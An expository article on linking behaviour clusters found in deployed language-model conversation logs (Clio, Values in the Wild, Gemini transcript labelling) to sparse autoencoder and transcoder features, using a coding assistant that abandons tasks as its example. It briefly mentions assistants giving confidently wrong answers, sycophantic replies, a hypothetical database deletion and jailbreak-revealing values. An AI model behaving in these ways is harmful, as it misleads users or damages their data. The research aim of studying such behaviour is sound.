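# Linking behaviour clusters in deployed language models to internal features

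## Conversations, activations and features

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Some researchers read people's conversations with a deployed model and sort them into behaviour clusters, groups of conversations in which the model does something similar. Others, working in mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's outputs by its internal computation. They have learned to extract long lists of features, internal signals that each tend to appear with one recognisable thing in the text. Nobody appears to have published a complete table linking the clusters to the features.

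Suppose a provider's staff notice a pattern in the logs of its coding assistant. The model edits the code after a failed test, the test fails again, and after four or five rounds the model writes a polite summary of its attempts and stops with the task unfinished. The staff group a few thousand such sessions into a cluster labelled "abandons a task after repeated errors". They also have a list of several million features for the same model, and they want to know whether any of these corresponds to the cluster. One feature might strengthen with each error message, or one might appear just before an apologetic sign-off, or nobody may be able to find a match. If the staff could settle this for every cluster, the share of clusters with a corresponding feature would roughly measure how much of the model's everyday behaviour interpretability can account for.

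### What a model computes for each token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the computation at layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

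$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part. The plus signs are the important thing here. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

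An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A session of 20,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore yields 800,000 activations, and no single one corresponds to the behaviour of giving up.

Individual neurons, the units inside the MLPs, are also hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) combine this with a second hypothesis, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so many concepts can share it with little interference as long as only a few are present at once.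 If both hypotheses hold, interpreting the activations means finding these directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned list. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Given an activation $x$ and a list of $F$ entries, the encoder computes a strength for every entry $i$:

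$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned direction that the encoder compares with the activation, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then adds the entries up in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

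Each entry is a feature: a direction $W^{\text{dec}}_i$, with a strength $f_i(x)$ that changes from token to token. The full list is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{i} \rVert_2\right]$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum after it penalises strength, which drives most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Other designs impose sparsity as a hard limit. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists one such variant, the TopK SAE, which keeps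 the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, the average token had fewer than 300 active features, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working features, so a dictionary's total size is a poor guide to how much it covers.

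Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found passages about a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, about guards on the bridge and about reaching it before sunset, so they named the feature after the bridge. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers commonly give each feature's strongest passages to a language model and ask it for a shared label, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

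Researchers can also name a feature by listing the words that its direction makes more likely. Shu and colleagues cite work in which these output-based descriptions looked more promising than input-based ones for interpreting and controlling what a model writes. In the coding assistant's abandoned sessions, a feature that is strong while the model *reads* about failure and a feature that pushes the model to *write* a farewell could both show up, and looking only at the passages where each is strongest may not be enough to tell them apart.

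To test how well feature labels fit, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand examples for each of four hand-picked features on a scale from 0 to 3. The text fitted the label very well where the feature was strongly active, but less well where it was weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when the text does fit its label. A provider needs that measurement to judge whether a feature was present throughout a given set of sessions.

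Feature labels can be checked more strictly in arithmetic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) plotted a feature's strength on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, and found many mistakes in labels they had based on example texts. One feature had seemed to respond to sums ending in 5, but the plot showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A label such as "about to give up" would be harder to get right, and there is no comparable complete set of inputs to check it against.

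### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A feature can be active in a session without affecting what the model does next. An attribution graph is a diagram of the estimated effects that active features have on one another and on the output for a single input.

SAEs are awkward for this purpose. The path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it runs through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and so the link between the two features changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues got around this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target: it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, again with a penalty for sparsity. Researchers call the entries of its list features too. Because the transcoder stands in for the MLP, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer,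 on the same token, becomes a simple product:

$$z_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$. The bracket depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input. Using transcoders instead of SAEs did not seem to make features harder to interpret, at least in a mid-sized test model. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

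Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to whole models with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To build a graph, they run the model on a single prompt and replace every MLP with the transcoder's approximation. They add back the approximation error at each layer and token as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns (which tokens draw on which) and the normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The patched model reproduces the original outputs exactly, and the direct effects of features on one another are linear.

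The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the linear paths between the two. The edges into a feature add up to the total that its threshold then acts on. Inside the patched model these weights are exact. For the real model they are first-order estimates, and Ameisen and colleagues compare the patched model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The same holds for simpler versions of the method: *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a separate transcoder for each layer, describes the frozen model as linear only locally, around the given input.

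Error nodes represent the part of the model's activations that the dictionary's features fail to capture. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, a garbled request for a password-stealing macro, the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal features had come from.

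Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The procedure takes the absolute edge weights, rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and collects them in a matrix $M$. The sum

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

then gives the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and prune the edges between them in a similar way. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. What remains still needs sorting by hand, because several features often share one role. Twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" turned out to have no single "say 'during'" feature in common.

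*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". A shortcut also runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and replaced them with "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

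These tests are necessary because a replacement model can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which the usual sparsity penalties can encourage. The Dallas prompt is also one of the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

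The Dallas graph also fits the coding assistant's case poorly, because it works backwards from one output token and abandoning a task does not correspond to any single token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) suggests starting instead from a direction in activation space that represents a whole action, such as a refusal. Little work has done this, and researchers would first have to find the direction.

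### Text embeddings and clusters

Behaviour clusters come from different tools, namely text embeddings and clustering algorithms. A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage, such as a message or a conversation summary. The model that produces it is trained to place passages of similar meaning close together. (The token vectors at the bottom of a language model are also called embeddings, but they are a different thing.) A clustering algorithm then groups nearby vectors. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. Hierarchical clustering typically merges the closest groups step by step, so an analyst can choose coarse or fine groups. With either method, the analyst influences how many behaviours are listed. The choice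 of text to embed matters at least as much. If the provider embeds the users' requests, the sessions will group by subject, such as Python or spreadsheets, whereas embedding short descriptions of what the model did may group the abandoned tasks together. Anthropic's system Clio applies this kind of clustering to summaries of real conversations.

Researchers also cluster features, and these clusters are easy to confuse with a list of behaviours. Hussein and colleagues group the 16,384 features of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and find that many of them concern programming. The clusters describe the features the SAE contains, but they don't show how often users will see the model behave in a particular way.

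### Why the two lists might be joined

The behaviour clusters and the SAE features are found independently. The SAE's loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not which behaviours matter to users or providers, and the clustering uses only text. So if the cluster "abandons a task after repeated errors" matched a handful of features, that would be some evidence that both methods had found a real regularity in the model. The provider could then monitor those features for a warning before the model stops, and interpretability researchers would know which few of several million features to examine first.

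This independence is only partial. A language model reading text often writes the names on both lists, so a cluster and a feature can have matching labels merely because the two labellers share a vocabulary. To compare them properly, researchers have to measure feature strengths in the actual sessions. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary has to be larger to contain features for rarer concepts. Transcripts of a coding assistant giving up after its fifth failed test may be very rare in an SAE's training text, even if they are common in one provider's logs.

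## What counts as a behaviour cluster in real usage

A behaviour cluster is a set of conversations or single turns grouped by something the model does. A turn is one complete message by the user or the assistant. A topic cluster contains conversations about the same subject, and a task cluster contains conversations in which users ask for the same kind of work. In the coding example, "Python" is a topic, "fix a failing test" is a task, and "abandons a task after repeated errors" is a behaviour.

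One way to tell whether a cluster describes the users or the model is to imagine replacing the model's replies with another model's while keeping the user's messages. If the conversation would stay in its cluster whatever the model wrote, the cluster describes the users' messages. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, deliberately builds such clusters from the user's turns alone. They are useful for comparing how different chatbots treat similar users, but they can't serve as a list of model behaviours.

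A single incident is one conversation. It may matter more than any cluster, for instance if an assistant deletes a customer's database. But with only one example, an analyst can't tell which features belong to the behaviour and which to that particular session.

### Hard cases

Refusals fit the definition well, because the model does much the same thing whether the request concerns weapons or song lyrics. Grouping conversations by task, however, spreads refusals across different clusters. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a map of task clusters that an analyst can colour by the share of refusals in each. Refusal appears on that map as a property of task clusters, not as a cluster of its own, so a researcher would find no cluster to match to a "refusal" feature.

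A tone is harder to define as a cluster because it varies by degree. An assistant can be slightly warm in nearly every reply and very warm in a few, with no natural point at which the behaviour begins. An analyst can set a threshold and call everything above it a cluster, but the threshold then determines the cluster's size. It is probably better to describe a tone by scoring every conversation than by assigning conversations to a group.

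Mistakes that the model does not notice raise a different problem, because the text alone may not reveal them. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. It found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. One of their eight types of failure is the "confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. A confident right answer looks the same from the outside, so only a labeller who knows better than the model did can identify this cluster. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labellers were much more capable than the models they judged, an advantage that a provider monitoring its newest model wouldn't have.

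The most common of the eight types, the "walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly and without explanation. The user ends these conversations, so the walkaway is not a behaviour cluster as defined here, although the model's failure may well have caused the user to leave.

A rare behaviour can form a cluster in the full logs but appear only once, or not at all, in a sample. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, a behaviour that occurs in one message in a million would occur about 2,600 times a day, which is plenty for a cluster. But a random sample of a million messages would contain one example on average, and about 37% of the time it would contain none.

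### How Clio builds its clusters

Clio is the best-documented system for clustering a provider's private conversations. Tamkin and colleagues drew samples for it in two ways. They either picked conversations at random, or picked individual outputs at random and kept only the latest one picked from each conversation. The second method gives long conversations more weight, so sessions that continue through five failed tests would make up a larger share of that sample.

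Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the transcript and answers a question in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details. For the main survey of a million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024, the question was "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" Another standard facet is the user's overall request.

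These answers can include some description of the assistant's behaviour. Of the three sample answers in the extraction prompt, one mentions that it took several attempts to get the right answer, and another mentions a refusal. But the researchers also start the model's answer for it, with words such as "The task is to", and a sentence that begins that way will rarely describe how the assistant performed.

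Next, an embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters $k$ to the size of the sample. They keep its value secret because an abuser could use it to work out how much coordinated activity can pass without forming its own cluster. They also describe the conversations as a continuous spread of types without clear gaps, so anyone who counts behaviours this way gets a number set by the choice of $k$.

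Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 summaries from inside each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that distinguish the cluster from those outside summaries.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, asks Claude to propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to its best parent and renames the parents to fit what they received. Each level shrinks by the same factor:

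$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$ and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters. The analyst chooses the size of the top level.

Clio protects privacy throughout the process. Its summaries and cluster descriptions omit private details, it drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and in a final audit a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. The size thresholds also remove rare behaviours, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding them. For safety investigations, Anthropic's staff switch off the thresholds and the final audit, and a small group can trace results back to accounts.

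Clio's design does not limit it to topics and tasks. An analyst could ask "What does the assistant do after its first attempt fails?" and leave every later step unchanged. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, nearly all of it for the facets. At that rate, collecting about a hundred examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour would require processing 100 million conversations, at a cost of roughly $49,000. A large provider could afford that, but k-means would still be unlikely to put so few of the conversations in their own cluster.

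### What Clio's validation tested

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio could recover a known distribution of topics by generating 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 categories such as financial planning and theological questions. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the category names and had it assign each cluster to one. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations.

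This is good evidence that the pipeline tracks subject matter, but much weaker evidence about behaviour, because every category described what the user wanted. A test for behaviour would plant conversations in which the assistant gives up, flatters or invents a source, spread each behaviour over many subjects, and check whether Clio groups the conversations by behaviour. The 94% also doesn't show that Clio would find the right categories unaided, because it was given their names. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the names, but judged the results by eye. Most groups were sensible, though many of the questions about geopolitics ended up in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

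Reviewers also checked the individual steps by hand. They found 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving some requests out of the summary of a long conversation. In an average cluster, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong, though these misplacements were often subtle.

The privacy audit covered 5,000 real conversations, although the paper's list of experimental runs gives 25,000 for the same benchmark. A model rated how easily the text at each stage could identify someone. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries contained private information. None of the cluster descriptions that analysts see fell below the acceptable level. The audit does not show whether the clusters are correct.

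### Labelling the model's turns separately

In a short exploratory project in 2026, researchers came closer to a list of behaviours by separating what the user wrote from what the model wrote. They called the method LLM-driven feature discovery and applied it to 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini. They split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses. A language model read one of these pieces at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable things about it, such as "Backtracks in reasoning" or "Sycophantic response". The researchers called these items features, but they are short text labels written by a model with no access to activations. They embedded the labels, clustered them separately for the three kinds of text, and had a model read 100 labels from each cluster and name it.

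They report 20,000 "user, thought, and response features", which could be the total or the number for each kind. Either way, this must be a count of clusters rather than individual labels, because ten labels for each of 100,000 pieces make a million. Many of the clusters clearly describe behaviour. In the thoughts, for example, they found Gemini considering whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, tracking how many tokens it could still write, and getting stuck in loops.

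The researchers then tested whether the user's side of a conversation predicts the model's side. For each of the 1,000 most common clusters of thoughts and responses, they trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the cluster as

$$P(y = 1 \mid u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i u_i)}}$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if user label $i$ is present and 0 if not, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the regression predicts):

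$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A high F1 is hard to achieve for uncommon behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and a predictor catches 800 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Those 1,980 false alarms reduce precision to 0.29, and F1 is 0.42.

Most clusters could not be predicted well. These were the best cases:

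| Piece | Cluster | F1 | Strongest user label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | HTTP status codes and errors | 0.89 | Dependence on external resources |
| Response | Portuguese language | 0.85 | Portuguese phrases |
| Response | Three-dimensional coordinates | 0.84 | Requests for voxel art |
| Response | Boxed final answers | 0.80 | Mathematical word problems |
| Response | Korean language | 0.78 | Korean language use |
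| Thought | Age estimation | 0.78 | Gender identification |
| Thought | Awareness of an exploration mode | 0.70 | Robotics topics |
| Thought | Detailed pose analysis | 0.60 | Character development |
| Thought | Game state analysis | 0.59 | Strategy guides |
| Thought | Comparative analysis | 0.53 | Questions about images |

The researchers call these clusters mostly obvious. A user who writes in Portuguese gets an answer in Portuguese, and someone who asks for art made of small cubes gets coordinates. Such clusters are nearly the same as topics or tasks. All the other thought clusters in the test scored below 0.53.

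With labels like these, knowing the topic and task is usually not enough to reconstruct the list of behaviours, so a provider has to label the model's turns as well. The test does not establish that Gemini's behaviour is largely independent of what users ask, because the labels may be too incomplete. The labelling model picked 10 to 20 interesting things from each piece, so a response could contain bullet points without receiving the label for them. The regression treats every such omission as an absence of the behaviour. A linear model would also miss a behaviour that depends on a particular combination of requests.

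The researchers thought of their method as a kind of "black box SAE", because it also turns a transcript into a sparse list of named items. An SAE assigns features to each token, with thousands active over a whole context, whereas the labelling model assigns a few dozen labels to whole blocks of text. The labels are easier to understand because each applies when a language model judges that it does, whereas an SAE feature applies when its direction helps to reconstruct the activation. Labelling needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes more compute, and the labels have no direct relation to the model's computation and provide no direction for steering it. The researchers also suggested judging such descriptions by how well they let a reader predict the model's responses. They did not compare their clusters with an SAE's features for the same transcripts.

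### A census of values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Clio's methods on a much larger scale to record the values shown in the model's replies. They took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values that the assistant showed in each conversation, where a value was any normative consideration that seemed to guide the response. For example, if someone complains about their role at work and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, it shows "personal agency". Claude named about four values per conversation and 3,307 distinct values in total, which the researchers clustered into 266 groups, then 26, then 5. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

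This passes the swap test, since another model could have answered the same complaint with different values. It also avoids a weakness of clustering whole conversations with k-means, which puts each conversation in exactly one cluster. A list of behaviours has to allow several labels for a single reply, because an assistant can be thorough, cautious and wrong at once.

Task still matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues compared how often each value appeared in each kind of task with how often it would appear if the two were unrelated, using the adjusted residual

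$$r_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}\,(1 - p_{i\cdot})(1 - p_{\cdot j})}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the observed number of cases of value $i$ in task $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the expected number, and $p_{i\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot j}$ are the overall shares of the value and the task. Anything above 4.33 counted as significant. "Historical accuracy" reached 24.55 in discussions of controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" turned up disproportionately in relationship advice. If a feature became active along with "historical accuracy", a researcher would still have to find out whether it responded to the value or just to history.

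Many of the values are also vague as descriptions of behaviour. The most common, "helpfulness", appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and it isn't obvious what the assistant did differently in those. Huang and colleagues also used Claude to judge Claude's responses, and they warn that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to see helpfulness. The rare values are more specific. A few conversations showed "dominance" or "amorality", and these led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which a user gets round the model's safety training.

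In a successor study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three newer models and 20 languages. They controlled statistically for task, topic and the user's own values, which addresses the "historical accuracy" problem. They then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four axes, such as warmth against rigour. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, as one would expect if tone is a matter of degree. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, as The Decoder points out.

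Because the 2026 study started from the 2025 list, it could not reveal a value that only the newer models express. Anthropic's Alignment Science team also used the list, building scenarios that force a choice between two of its 3,307 values and giving them to twelve models. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a mid-level version of the list to classify arguments between models, but cautions that the list reflects assistant-style chats with one model family.

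### Public stand-ins for deployment data

Few people outside a provider can read its logs, so most researchers use two public collections, both now old. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that users had with 25 models between April and August 2023, on the Vicuna demo and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and often open with adversarial or explicit prompts. The dataset's own paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), instead presents them as conversations "in the wild". When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the collection, one large cluster was "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". A census based on LMSYS-Chat-1M would therefore probably find far more refusals than ordinary use produces.

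WildChat is closer to everyday use. Its 1,039,785 conversations come from people who received free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their transcripts. But free access skews the sample of users, and Clio found that a large share of the conversations were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Requests for personal advice are rare. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) finds only 92 among 10,000 opening messages. In Potts and Sudhof's sample, 63% of the conversations had a single user turn, so they can't show behaviour that takes several turns to appear, such as an assistant giving up after the fifth error.

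Researchers often filter these collections further. Potts and Sudhof dropped conversations that consisted of an immediate refusal, along with those tagged adversarial or explicit. That made sense for studying failures in ordinary use, but the same sample would badly distort a study of refusals.

The models in WildChat are mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and newer ones behave differently. To estimate how much this matters, Potts and Sudhof had four current models write new responses to 2,000 single-turn conversations. Failures became much less common, but most were still invisible and the mix of types stayed similar. This is mildly reassuring for a list of failures, but it can't show anything about behaviours that develop over several turns. OpenAI also hasn't released the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, so outside researchers who want to compare behaviours with features can't compute the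 activations behind the original replies and have to run the text through another model.

### How the method changes the list

Suppose the provider now wants to report coverage, the share of behaviour clusters that match at least one of the model's features. The number of clusters and what they group depend on choices made before anyone looks at a feature.

A behaviour can be lost before clustering starts if the embedded text leaves it out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) clusters 202,590 donated conversations by their first ten turns, on the reasonable assumption that users usually make their topic clear early. An assistant giving up in the twelfth turn would not affect the clusters. The study's pipeline ran separately for each country and produced between 36 and 53 topics, leaving 5 to 9% of conversations outside any topic.

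The wording of the prompt also matters. In *ClusterFusion* (2025), a language model extracts the topics and assigns the records to them. Adding a little background knowledge and some general preferences to the prompt raised accuracy on one specialised dataset from 53.8% to 66.0%, although the prompt never listed the target clusters. The effect on general benchmarks was negligible. Behaviours such as "gives up too early" are probably more like the specialised case, since analysts will disagree about where they begin.

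The labels can also depend on what the labelling model sees. Potts and Sudhof had two models label the type of failure in raw transcripts, and the models' agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.81 when the models instead saw only a short report of signals tagged in each turn, such as an implicit refusal or a frustrated user. Some of that improvement may come from both models reading the same report rather than from better judgement.

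How much the choice of embedding matters depends on how the method uses it. *RAILS* (2026) uses the embedding only to find candidate clusters, and a language model makes the final decision. Swapping the embedding changed one standard quality score by at most about a point, while swapping the language model changed it by several. Clio forms its clusters directly from the embeddings, so there is less reason to expect the choice to have little effect. The clusters also depend on what the method groups by. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), the same observations of people's activity fall into different groups when sorted by meaning, concept or underlying motive. Researchers can also group conversations by SAE features, but then the list of clusters is no longer independent of the SAE's dictionary.

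The number of clusters has the most direct effect on coverage. In *Values in the Wild*, five values, from "helpfulness" to "thoroughness", account for nearly 24% of all recorded occurrences. If researchers found matching features for only those five, coverage would be 0.15% counted by value and nearly 24% weighted by occurrence. If they instead used the five top-level groups for the same conversations and found features for the practical and epistemic ones, coverage would be 40% by count and over half by occurrence.

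Comparisons on a fixed list may be more reliable than the absolute figures. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) scores several ways of describing clusters of research papers under two embedding models, one of which Clio uses. The scores changed with the embedding model, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. If the same is true of behaviour clusters, a provider could learn which of two dictionaries covers more of its list without relying much on either percentage.

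## What it takes for features to account for a behaviour

A coverage figure depends on what counts as a match as well as on the list of clusters. Reading it as a measure of how much interpretability has found also requires an argument, which has four steps:

1. The cluster reflects something the model does.
2. What a model does regularly has an internal cause.
3. A good method would express that cause in a few features.
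4. So a cluster without a match marks something the method has missed.

### Objections to the four steps

A clustering algorithm returns clusters from any data, and a language model can write a plausible name for almost any of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of topic modelling, where labels can impose meaning on arbitrary clusters. If "abandons a task after repeated errors" were such a cluster, it would have no cause to find, and the lack of a matching feature would not indicate a flaw in the dictionary. Before examining any features, the provider can rerun the clustering with another embedding and another number of clusters to see whether the clusters persist, and check that membership changes when a different model writes the replies. Clusters that fail these checks shouldn't count towards coverage.

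The model computes every word it writes from its activations, so the second step is true in a trivial sense, but a regular behaviour may not have a single cause. In one abandoned session, the model may have wrongly blamed a library it can't edit. In another, it may have nearly run out of room for text. In a third, the software around the model may have inserted an instruction to wrap up after five attempts, so the cause worth knowing about is in the software. Even a perfect dictionary might therefore contain no single feature for the cluster. The best reply is to allow partial matches. If a feature is active in only 30% of the abandoned sessions but hardly anywhere else, it may well correspond to one of several causes, and the provider can split the cluster by cause.

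Researchers often assume the third step. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, starts from the idea that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to one direction in activation space. An SAE may nevertheless prefer a superficial cue to the behaviour itself, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show with a simplified model. They write the activation behind a stretch of reasoning as

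$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that usually accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies with how the model phrases and orders its steps, and it is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. A sparsity penalty of size $\lambda$ then sets every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue is one large coordinate and easily survives. The rest consists of many small coordinates, and the expected share of its energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

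$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coordinate. At $u = 1$ the bound is 48%. Spreading the same energy over four times as many directions doubles $u$ and lowers the bound to about 5%.

Ma, Liang and colleagues offer this as motivation for their experiments, and it leaves out how a real SAE learns its directions. It also assumes that the varied part shares no common direction. If the model enters the same internal state whenever it is about to give up, however it words its farewell, that state would behave like the cue and an SAE could find it, but nobody knows in advance whether the model does this.

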